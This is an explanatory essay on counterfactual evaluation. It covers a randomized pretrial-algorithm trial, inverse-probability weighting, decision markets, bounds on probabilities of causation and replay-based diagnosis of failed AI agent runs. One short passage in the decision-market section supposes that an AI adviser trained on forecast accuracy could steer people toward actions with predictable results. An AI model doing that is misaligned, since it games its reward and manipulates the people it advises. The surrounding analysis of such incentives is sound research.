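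*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

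Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The detailed analyses use interim data on 1,891 people's first arrests in the study, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and 25% with it, so the advice had some influence.

### What the trial identifies

Let Y(0) be the outcome under a signature bond, with 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. A judge can make two kinds of error. A missed risk is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. An unnecessary bail is a demand for cash from someone who would not have been arrested again under a signature bond. Only missed risks can be identified from the records, because Y(0) is missing whenever the judge demands cash. Some of these defendants pay and go home, but their behaviour reveals Y(1), the outcome under cash bail.

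Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to measure the change in unnecessary bail without observing a single instance of it. Every defendant with Y(0) = 0 receives either a signature bond or an unnecessary bail, so

share with unnecessary bail + share with a signature bond and no new arrest = share with Y(0) = 0.

The right-hand side is the same in both arms, apart from chance, because the last digit of a case number is unrelated to how a defendant would behave. So if the printout raises the share of defendants with a signature bond and no new arrest by one percentage point, it must lower the share with unnecessary bail by one percentage point.

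Imai, Jiang and colleagues published the counts needed for this calculation.

| Decision and outcome | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

Missed risks fell by 1.1 points and unnecessary bail by 0.7, so the total error rate fell by about 1.7 points. The standard error of that total is 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 5-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in either kind of error when they used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics.

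The trial identifies the difference in error rates between the arms, but it only bounds the error rate in each. When the judge did not have the score, 25.2% of defendants received cash bail. That bail could have been unnecessary for anywhere from none to all of them, so the judge's total error rate was between 22.4% and 47.6%.

Even the difference depends on signature bonds carrying the same supervision and other conditions in both arms. The recommendation also covered supervision, and the judge could add conditions such as monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis left out. If the printout led the judge to order closer supervision for some people on signature bonds, it could have prevented new arrests without changing any bail decision. The calculation would then wrongly show a fall in unnecessary bail.

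Judges could also have applied what they learned from the printouts to cases without one, which would make the two arms more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that judges did not do this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the estimated effect changes when researchers distribute the printouts differently among judges.

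### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the full trial after a two-year follow-up. The printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge did not. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the printout and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

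Danser and colleagues suspect that the score separated high-risk defendants from low-risk ones poorly. Their evidence is that the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. But this comparison includes only defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, so it has the same weakness as the invented example. If the riskiest high-scoring defendants stayed in jail, the score would look less informative than it was. Danser and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

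The result is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The score without a judge

The algorithm never decided a case on its own in the trial, but its recommendations are on file for every one. They can differ from the judge's decisions in only two ways.

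In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the algorithm recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond. Y(0) is recorded for these cases. For each of these defendants who had no new arrest, the judge avoided an unnecessary bail that the algorithm would have imposed. In another 89 cases, the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash bail. Y(0) is missing for these cases, so following the algorithm could have avoided any number of unnecessary bails from 0 to 89.

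The algorithm alone must therefore do worse on unnecessary bail if more than 89 of the 195 had no new arrest. Of all the defendants with signature bonds in this arm, 70% had no new arrest. At that rate, about 137 of the 195 would have had no new arrest, and the algorithm would have increased unnecessary bail by 48 to 137 cases, or 5 to 15 percentage points.

Using the actual outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The difference in missed risks was not significant. Which decision-maker is better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is relative to a missed risk, so they tried ratios from 0.01 to 100. The judge was clearly better when one unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed risk. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better.

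The same method works for any system whose recommendations researchers can compute for the old cases, including systems that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an openly available language model. They gave it the inputs to the risk score and asked for a decision on each defendant. Llama 3 also would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, with no significant difference in missed risks. The test was narrow because the model was not given the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said. A newer model with the whole file might do better, and researchers could use the trial data to check.

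### Bail that would prevent nothing

These comparisons count cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have had a new arrest under a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants in Dane County, so many of the "correct" bail decisions probably did not prevent an arrest. An algorithm could therefore do well on this measure without identifying the defendants whose behaviour bail would change.

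In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) separate four kinds of defendant by whether they would be arrested again with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would have no new arrest under either decision, and "hopeless" ones would have one under both. "Preventable" defendants would have a new arrest only without cash bail, and "backlash" defendants only with it. A risk score cannot distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones because it forecasts only Y(0), the outcome without cash bail, which is 1 (a new arrest) for both.

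They applied these distinctions to 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The researchers obtained everything the judges saw, including the police officers' accounts, which makes it more believable that defendants with similar files were comparable, whichever decision they received. Nobody can sort individual defendants into the four groups, but the researchers could estimate the average value of a set of decisions by assuming this comparability and placing some limits on how the values of the two outcomes combine.

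Whether judges did better with the score depended on the penalties assigned to bail, new arrests and regret over unnecessary bail. Judges in Utah were harsher than the algorithm, unlike the judge in Dane County, and seeing the score made them more lenient. The higher the penalty for cash bail, the more often the analysis favoured giving judges the score.

### Randomizing the action

Randomizing the action itself fills in more of the missing outcomes. Suppose an organization has 1,000 cases and randomly gives 100 of them an alternative to its usual action. Of those 100, 20 go badly, compared with 90 of the other 900. The rates are 20% and 10%, so the alternative raises the rate of bad outcomes by an estimated 10 points. The standard error is

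√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 900) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group, so it grows quickly as randomization becomes rarer.

| Chance of the alternative | Cases given it, out of 1,000 | Standard error, in points | Total cases needed for a standard error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2.2 | about 310 |
| 10% | 100 | 4.1 | about 1,060 |
| 5% | 50 | 5.7 | about 2,060 |
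| 1% | 10 | 12.7 | about 10,060 |

The chance need not be the same for every case, provided that the organization records it. The analyst then divides each outcome by the chance that the case had of receiving the action it got. This is inverse-probability weighting. If Y(1) is the outcome under the alternative, p is a case's chance of receiving it and n is the total number of cases, then

estimated mean of Y(1) = (1/n) × the sum of Y/p over the cases that received the alternative.

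In the example, each of the 20 bad outcomes counts as 1/0.1 = 10, which gives 200 out of 1,000, or 20% as before.

The weights matter when some cases have a higher chance of getting the alternative than others. Suppose 500 cases are close calls with a 50% chance of getting it, and the other 500 are clear cases with a 2% chance. Under the alternative, 10% of the close calls and 50% of the clear cases would go badly, an average of 30%. The organization would give the alternative to about 250 close calls, of which 25 would go badly, and 10 clear cases, of which 5 would. The raw rate is 30 out of 260, or less than 12%. Weighting counts each bad outcome among the close calls twice and each one among the clear cases 50 times, which gives 300 out of 1,000, the correct 30%.

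An evaluator can grade an AI system's forecasts in the same way, by dividing the squared error of each forecast by the chance of the action it concerns. On average, this gives the score that the forecasts for that action would get if every case received it. As with trial results, good scores would not be evidence about individual effects.

### Paying for honest forecasts about every action

A forecaster who knows that only some forecasts will be checked may have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each possible action before a decision-maker chooses one.

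In their example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. Experts earn money by improving the forecast for the developer the manager hires. If this expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for being right about A.

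The remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide each expert's score by the chance of the action taken. Suppose the manager hires A with a chance of 5% and pays for reductions in squared error. Moving A's forecast from 60% to 70% reduces the squared error by 0.07 if A finishes on time and raises it by 0.13 if not. Dividing by 0.05 turns these into a gain of 1.4 and a loss of 2.6. The expert, who believes that A has a 70% chance, expects

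0.05 × (0.7 × 1.4 − 0.3 × 2.6) = 0.01.

The expected reward is still 0.01 if the chance of hiring A is 50%, because the division cancels that chance. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the manager towards A, and a false forecast for B lowers the forecaster's expected reward.

Chen, Kash and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule works without the randomness. If an action has no chance of being taken, no outcome can affect the score for a forecast about it. Experts who disagree only about that action would then expect the same score from any given report, so honesty cannot be strictly best for all of them. The result assumes that experts care only about their expected score for each forecast. An expert who wants A to get the job for other reasons could still have reason to lie.

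The same incentive could affect an AI adviser whose training rewards accurate forecasts of the results of whichever action people take after hearing its advice. The adviser could raise its score by steering people towards actions with predictable results.

Payments vary widely when an action is unlikely to be chosen. If the chance is 1%, every gain and loss is 100 times its ordinary size, and the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes applying this method to bets on whether scientific findings will replicate. Each study could have a 5% chance of being repeated, and bets on the chosen studies would pay 20 times the usual amount.

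*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes avoid randomizing if the experts report at the same time, since none of them knows which action the combined reports will favour. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, considers another way to avoid randomizing, which is to ask one expert only to recommend an action. That may be enough for someone who only needs a decision, but it does not supply tested forecasts for the options that nobody chose.

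### Objections to deciding by lot

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that randomizing an action means sometimes taking one that looks worse given the available forecasts. This might be acceptable when a manager is choosing a developer, but it is much harder to defend when a defendant could go to jail, or a patient could miss a treatment, because of a random number.

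One reply is to keep the chance of receiving the alternative small. This lowers each person's risk but barely reduces the number of people who receive the alternative before the study reaches a given precision. In the table above, a standard error of 4 points requires about 106 such people at a chance of 10% and about 101 at a chance of 1%. The smaller chance mainly spreads these cases over a larger group and a longer period.

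Another option is to randomize only near-ties, where the decision-maker has no strong view about which action is better. A lottery then does little harm to each person, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. But the results apply only to near-ties. In clear cases the alternative action is never taken, so no weighting can recover its missing outcomes, and a system that forecasts those outcomes badly would still pass the test.

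Dane County randomized which cases came with a printout of the algorithm's advice. The judge decided every case, and defendants without a printout received the county's ordinary procedure. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this is possible even where the law requires a human to decide. Randomizing the advice seems the easiest of these designs to justify, although withholding it would have been a loss to defendants if the advice had turned out to help. Greiner, quoted in the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), argued that untested reforms carry risks too: "Sometimes reforms adopted with the best of intentions have bad effects."

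The county ended randomization four years before the final report found no benefit. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, which left later cases without a comparison group.

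## Bounding the chance that a drug caused a particular death

Even a court that randomized every decision would learn only average effects. But we can use those averages to rule out many answers about individuals with simple arithmetic.

Suppose 70% of the patients in a large trial recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. Every patient belongs to one of four response types, defined by their potential outcomes. The last two columns of the table describe two populations that would each produce exactly these results.

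| Response type | Y(1) | Y(0) | Share if as few as possible are helped | Share if as many as possible are helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 1 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | 0% | 30% |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

To see why these are the extremes, let h be the share of patients whom the treatment harms. The 50% who recover without treatment are these patients and those who recover either way, so 50% − h recover either way. The 70% who recover with treatment are those who recover either way and those the treatment helps, so it helps 20% + h. The remaining 30% − h recover in neither case. No share can be negative, so h is between 0% and 30%, and the share helped is between 20% and 50%.

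If p1 is the recovery rate with treatment and p0 the rate without it, the general formula is

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Helped patients are those who would recover with treatment but not without it, so they cannot outnumber the patients who would recover with treatment or the patients who would not recover without it. The smaller of these two groups gives the upper bound. The upper and lower bounds meet only if the outcome is certain under one of the actions, however large the trial. For example, if nobody recovers without treatment, every recovery is due to it.

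The same arithmetic bounds the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a patient who took the treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. For patients in the trial, this equals the share helped divided by the share who recover with treatment, so it lies between 20/70 and 50/70, or 29% and 71%. In the four-patient example, the answer was two in three for the original population and one in three for the altered one, and these were the two ends of such a range.

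### Combining a trial with records

*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) describes the "but for" test that courts usually apply in lawsuits over harmful drugs. Under this test, the drug caused the injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. If the claimant has to show that this is more probable than not, the court needs to know whether the probability of necessity exceeds 50%.

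The outcome is now a death, so p1 and p0 are death rates, and the patients who matter are those who die only if they take the drug. Without confounding, the probability of necessity is at least (p1 − p0)/p1, which equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk p1/p0. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability above 50%. They consider this rule conservative. A claimant who falls short may still be right, because the upper bound on the probability is usually 100%.

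Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom of a disease and died. The manufacturer cites a trial in which the relative risk was only 1.14 (16/14). That result puts the probability of necessity between 12.5% and 100%. The claimant replies that the trial covered all patients with the symptom, whereas Mr A chose to take the drug, and produces records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take it.

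| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Records, chose the drug | Records, declined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The records alone make the drug look protective, since people who declined it died 14 times as often as those who took it. The manufacturer objects that such data may be badly biased, because terminally ill patients might be more inclined than others to take the drug.

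Yet together, the two sources show that the probability of necessity is 100%. In the trial, 14 of every 1,000 patients died without the drug, so if none of the 2,000 people in the records had taken it, 28 would have died. The 28 deaths among people who declined the drug account for all of these expected deaths. Without the drug, then, all 1,000 people who chose it would have survived, including the two who died.

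In general, let q be the overall death rate in the records, a the share of people in the records who chose the drug and died, and b the share who declined it and survived. Then

max(0, (q − p0)/a) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0 − b)/a).

In the lawsuit, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions.

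The trial gives the number of deaths to expect without the drug, and the records show which group those deaths fell in. The records are informative because of the confounding that the manufacturer complained about. In this population, all the terminally ill people avoided the drug, so nobody who chose it and died was terminally ill.

The argument requires two assumptions: that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that a person's outcome does not depend on whether that person chose the drug or a researcher assigned it. It requires no assumption about how the drug works.

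The argument also requires extremely precise numbers, which Tian and Pearl admit they contrived. If 15 patients per 1,000 had died without the drug instead of 14, the expected number of deaths would have been 30, and the lower bound would have dropped from 100% to 0. With 13, the two sources would have been inconsistent. In a group of 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the count by nearly 4. The trial would need about 1.4 million patients without the drug to reduce the standard error of the lower bound to 10 percentage points, even if the records contained no error.

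The same figures are less decisive about Mr B, who declined the drug, survived and now wonders whether to start taking it. If all 2,000 people had taken the drug, 32 would have died, including 30 who in fact declined it. At most 28 of those 30 died without it, so between 2 and 30 of the 972 survivors like Mr B would have died with the drug, a risk of 0.2% to 3.1%. The trial's average death rate of 1.6% with the drug does not apply to Mr B, because his choice and survival are both evidence about how the drug would affect him.

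*Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example with less extreme numbers. In a trial, 53% of people escape infection with a vaccine and 48% without it, so the vaccine protects between 5% and 52% of people. In records of 1,500 people who chose whether to be vaccinated, only 20% escaped infection, but the trial implies that 53% would have if everyone had been vaccinated. The extra 33 points can only come from people who declined the vaccine, caught the infection and would have escaped it if vaccinated. Combining the trial and the records narrows the range to between 33% and 41%.

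Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective. But its average benefit is only 5 percentage points, so the same bounds imply that 28% to 36% of people would catch the infection only if vaccinated.

### Narrowing the range with patients' characteristics

Suppose half the patients were young and half old in the trial where 70% recovered with treatment and 50% without it. Among the young, 90% recover either way. Among the old, 50% recover with treatment and 10% without it. The treatment can help at most 10% of the young, because only 10% of them fail to recover without it, and it helps between 40% and 50% of the old. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with 20% to 50% when patients aren't split by age. With trial data alone, splitting patients into groups raises the lower bound only if the treatment raises recovery in some groups and lowers it in others.

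Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, applied this method to 192 breast-cancer patients, grouped by disease stage at diagnosis. They bounded the share of patients who would die with a high receptor level but survive with a low one. They had no trial, so they had to assume that nothing confounded the comparison among patients at the same stage. Grouping by stage lowered the upper bound from 23.7% to 16.8% but left the lower bound at 0.

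It also lowered the upper bound on the probability of necessity from 100% to 77.8%. Nine of the 31 patients with high levels who died were in stage 3. Only 2 of the 14 stage 3 patients with low levels survived. At that rate, at most about two of the nine could have survived with a low level, so the improvement depends on the outcomes of those 14 patients.

Finer groups give narrower bounds in principle, but many soon contain too few people to estimate those bounds reliably. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics and five million people in each of two data sources. Only 529 of the 32,768 possible combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in each source.

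Deja's method instead learns a few broad groups whose members tend to make similar choices and have similar outcomes. In one set of simulated populations, the range for the share of people the treatment helped was 25.3 percentage points wide without using any characteristics and 13.0 points wide using all of them. Three groups learned from 1,500 people reduced it to 14.9 points. Grouping people by general resemblance did equally well until Deja added characteristics unrelated to the treatment's effect. This simpler method then sorted people by those characteristics and did not narrow the range.

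### Assuming that the treatment harms nobody

A stronger assumption that narrows the range is that the treatment never harms anyone, which statisticians call monotonicity. In the table of response types, h is then 0, so the treatment helps exactly 20% of patients, and the probability of necessity is 20/70, or about 29%. If we assume instead that a harmful exposure never prevents the outcome, Mr B's risk would be 0.2%, the bottom of the range.

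Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR as the share of cases due to an exposure. Tian and Pearl show that this is correct only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the disease. If the exposure sometimes prevents the disease, 1 − 1/RR is a lower bound.

Dawid and Musio point out that monotonicity is generally untestable. But data can sometimes refute it. If a treatment never harms anyone, the recovery rate when some people take it must lie between the rates when nobody does and when everybody does. In Li and Pearl's example, 20% of the people in the records escaped infection, far below the range of 48% to 53%, so the vaccine must harm some people. In the lawsuit, the death rate in the records, 15 per 1,000, lies between the trial's 14 and 16, so the assumption that the drug never prevents a death passes this test but could still be false.

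### When one decision follows another

Some counterfactual questions concern a series of decisions, such as how to treat a patient with sepsis each day, and the uncertainty compounds with each one. If a patient's chance of staying stable under a different treatment lies between 80% and 100% on each of ten days, the chance of staying stable for all ten lies between 11% and 100%.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives formulas for the bounds at each step from the probabilities of each action's results. It also adds two assumptions to exclude implausible answers. One is that an outcome that actually occurred can't be less likely than usual in the counterfactual case. The assumptions did not narrow the bounds much, with the average width falling from 0.140 to 0.138 in a simulation of sepsis treatment and from 0.646 to 0.552 in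 a highly random navigation task.

Even wide bounds can help a planner, who can choose the plan with the best worst case. In the sepsis simulation, plans chosen this way had an average worst-case score of 1,660, compared with −85 for plans based on a single assumed causal model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, also allows for error in the estimated probabilities.

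### Grading answers with bounds

An evaluator can use bounds to grade an AI system's answers. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. If the system reports that the treatment helped 60% of patients, it is wrong, whatever the unobserved outcomes were. Answers of 25% and 45% get the same grade, because the evidence is compatible with both.

The evaluator has to allow for sampling error before rejecting an answer. With 500 patients in each arm, a margin of two standard errors would extend the acceptable range from 20–50% to about 14–54%. When several data sources are combined, the lower bound is the largest of several noisy estimates, and chance has often pushed the largest one up. The upper bound is too low for the same reason. In Deja's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true ends of the range as little as 78.5% of the time, so an evaluator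 who relied on them would mark some correct answers wrong. Deja raised that minimum to 93.0% by using half of the data to choose the estimate and the other half to calculate it.

A model trained on this rule would learn to avoid impossible answers. For example, it would stop crediting the treatment with all 70% of recoveries, because some patients would have recovered anyway. To stay within the range on new cases, it would also have to learn to predict recovery rates under each action.

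But the model would not learn where in the range the truth lies. It would get full marks whether it always answered on the assumption that treatments harm nobody, which gives 20% here, or always chose the midpoint, 35%. Training would probably leave the model using whichever method it already used. When the range runs from 0 to 100%, every answer passes. The model would also not learn to distinguish between two patients with the same recorded characteristics, because they have the same range even if the treatment helped only one of them.

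Yes-or-no answers cannot be checked either if the range includes 50%. Using only the trial, an evaluator could not refute the answer that the drug probably killed Mr A or the answer that it probably did not.

Asking for the range itself would be better. The data and the stated assumptions determine both ends, so the evaluator can check the answer. In the example, "20% to 50%" is correct, "30% to 40%" is too narrow and "0 to 100%" is too wide. A model trained this way would learn to report how much uncertainty remains given the evidence, though it still would not learn which patients the treatment helped.

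### Should anyone ask for these numbers?

Dawid's objection to counterfactuals applies to the table of response types, since each row describes both potential outcomes of the same patient. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that doctors don't need to know how many patients are of each type. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Given those rates, the treatment could help anywhere from 28% to 49% of patients and harm anywhere from none to 21%. Whatever the true percentages are, treating everyone leads to a recovery rate of 49%, and no other policy based on the same information can do better.

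They also doubt that both potential outcomes exist. If chance events after the treatment affect recovery, there may be no fact about how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) assumes that each person's potential outcomes are fixed, but mainly to make reasoning about individuals possible. Without that assumption, the evaluator would be grading answers to a question that has no true answer.

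Dawid and Senn object on ethical grounds that any policy that departs from maximizing recoveries will lead to fewer of them. They call the use of counterfactuals in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Deja uses an example from Mueller and colleagues to show what could go wrong. A health authority is short of vaccine and wants to give it first to the people most likely to survive only if vaccinated. Trial data show that between 20% and 57% of older patients and between 10% and 55% of younger ones would survive only if vaccinated. Records narrow these ranges to 20–40% and 40–55%, which puts the younger patients first.

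But the lower ends of the two trial ranges are also the vaccine's average effects, so 100 doses would save a net 20 older patients or 10 younger ones. Ranking the groups by how many people the vaccine saves overlooks the 30–45% of younger patients who, on these figures, would die only if vaccinated. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general point that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under a policy that takes counterfactual outcomes into account than under one based on average effects.

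Mueller and Pearl replied that counterfactual reasoning is vital to good decisions, and gave an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seems to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) found that Mueller and Pearl had used the patient records only in the counterfactual analysis, not in the ordinary one. It proves that, under their own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm if both use the same information.

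The remaining disagreement is partly about values. Some people think it is worse to kill a patient who would have survived than to fail to save one who would have died. They would care whether Dawid and Senn's treatment helps 49% of patients and harms 21%, or helps 28% and harms nobody, even though 49% recover in both cases. For anyone who cares only about the number of recoveries, the objection seems right about treatment decisions.

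A court, by contrast, has to decide whether the drug killed Mr A. He is dead, so there is no treatment left to choose. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) observes that the law is mostly concerned with the causes of an outcome in an individual case, while most scientific research studies the effects of an action. Dawid accepts that questions about what caused an outcome need counterfactuals, and warns in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) that people underestimate how hard such questions are to model.

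In Tian and Pearl's lawsuit, the trial and the records together show that Mr A would have survived without the drug, if the figures are exact and the two assumptions hold. The manufacturer therefore goes too far in dismissing such claims as "purely metaphysical". But cases this clear are rare. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best possible data on a drug's effects generally leave a range for the probability that it caused a particular injury. If that range runs from 12.5% to 100%, a court must still rule for one side, and the burden of proof determines which. An AI system that answers the same question can report the range instead of picking a side.

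## Rerunning a software agent or a language model with one thing changed

An engineer can often save a program's complete state, run the program, then restore the saved state and run the program again with one thing changed. This is called replay. A court cannot do the equivalent with Mr A, which would mean sending him back to the day he started taking the drug. Replay comes close to Holland's scientific solution, because the same unit receives both actions. The second run also starts from a copy of the original state, so the first run cannot have affected it.

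Software is an exception because a program's next step depends only on its instructions, stored data and inputs, including any random numbers, and a computer can copy all of these exactly. A complete copy given the same inputs repeats the original run, so if one thing is changed, any difference that follows must come from that change. The same is true of simulated worlds such as strategy games.

### Repairing a failed run

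An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund. When a run fails, its developer wants to know which action would have made it succeed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked 13 AI models this question and checked their answers by replay.

The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In a typical task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy instead of an outdated one, deduct earlier refunds and avoid confusing the customer with someone with the same name. A program then compares the final records, to the cent, with the correct result.

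A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole record of a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action. Scoring the answer takes four steps:

1. The software starts the task afresh and repeats the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen step, checking that every result matches the record exactly.
2. It carries out the diagnoser's action in place of the agent's.
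3. The same agent continues by itself until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software does this five times from the same point, because the agent's choices are partly random.
4. The software repeats the procedure with the agent's original action, again five times, and subtracts that success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

The subtraction, a kind of placebo test, is needed because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try, and a useless diagnosis would otherwise get credit for that success. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again. Even so, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when they replayed the original action from a randomly chosen step.

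The diagnoser also cannot pass instructions to the agent. The software deletes any stated reason for the action and shortens most other text, so the replacement can work only by changing the records or through what the agent learns from the result.

In one 44-step run, the agent issued several refunds and then sent the customer an inadequate email at step 43. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

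| Replacement action | Models | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| A different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| A larger refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

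The last proposal made things worse. Replaying the original refund at step 42 succeeded three times, probably because the agent then had to write the email again and often got it right. The larger refund was apparently wrong, and the agent could not take it back.

With only five runs on each side, the standard error of a single score can be as high as 32 points, so the researchers averaged over 62 failures. Grok 4.7, made by xAI, had the highest average, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. But none of the differences between the 78 pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. In a separate test, using that setting raised Haiku's score by 15.2 points. There were five failures that no model repaired.

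In another test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had scored +45.2 when diagnosing failures afterwards, scored +30.6 on the same runs. It often stepped in early to make the agent read a document, which left the later decision to the agent. The other three models that took both tests had no significant difference between their two scores. So at least one model was worse at preventing failures than its diagnoses of known failures suggested.

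### A repair that works and the mistake that started it

Earlier benchmarks graded a diagnosis by whether it named the step that a person or a model had labelled as decisive. Such labels can be easy to guess. According to research that Canale and Soulis cite, always naming the last step matches the label 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

Replay removes that shortcut, since a single action at the last step is often too late to fix the problem. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step but let it choose the action, its score fell by 17.1 points, to +28.1.

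Scoring the models against labels would also have changed their ranking. If the label for each failure had been the step that the other models chose most often, GPT-6 Astra would have come first, but it came eighth when scored by replay. Agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong is evidently a different skill from finding an action that would have made it succeed.

A successful repair does not show where the problem began. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A diagnoser could make it read the policy at step 5 or issue the correct refund at step 40. If both changes lead to success, both answers get full marks, even though only the first corrects the original mistake. The score also doesn't depend on the diagnoser's written explanation, so a diagnoser could get full marks for choosing the right action for the wrong reason.

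An operator who wants to know what would have worked needs only the repair, but a researcher studying why agents fail also needs to know which step was decisive. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tries to find that step by having the agent make each decision again. Redoing an early decision also means redoing all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because redoing it gives the agent another chance at the step that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redoing the decision changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount.

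This rule can't divide responsibility between steps. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of going wrong when the agent redoes it. Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, so each seems to account for 70 points. Redoing both lowers it to 9%, a fall of only 91 points. The Shapley value, a standard way to share credit, averages each step's effect over the possible orders of redoing them. The step redone first gets 70 points and the other gets 21, so each step's average is 45.5. In a synthetic test with the same total, Shah's estimates for the two steps were 44 and 45 points.

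### What a replay has to restore

These results depend on restoring the earlier state completely. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, checked this for AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email, music and payment apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an old collection, without calling a language model.

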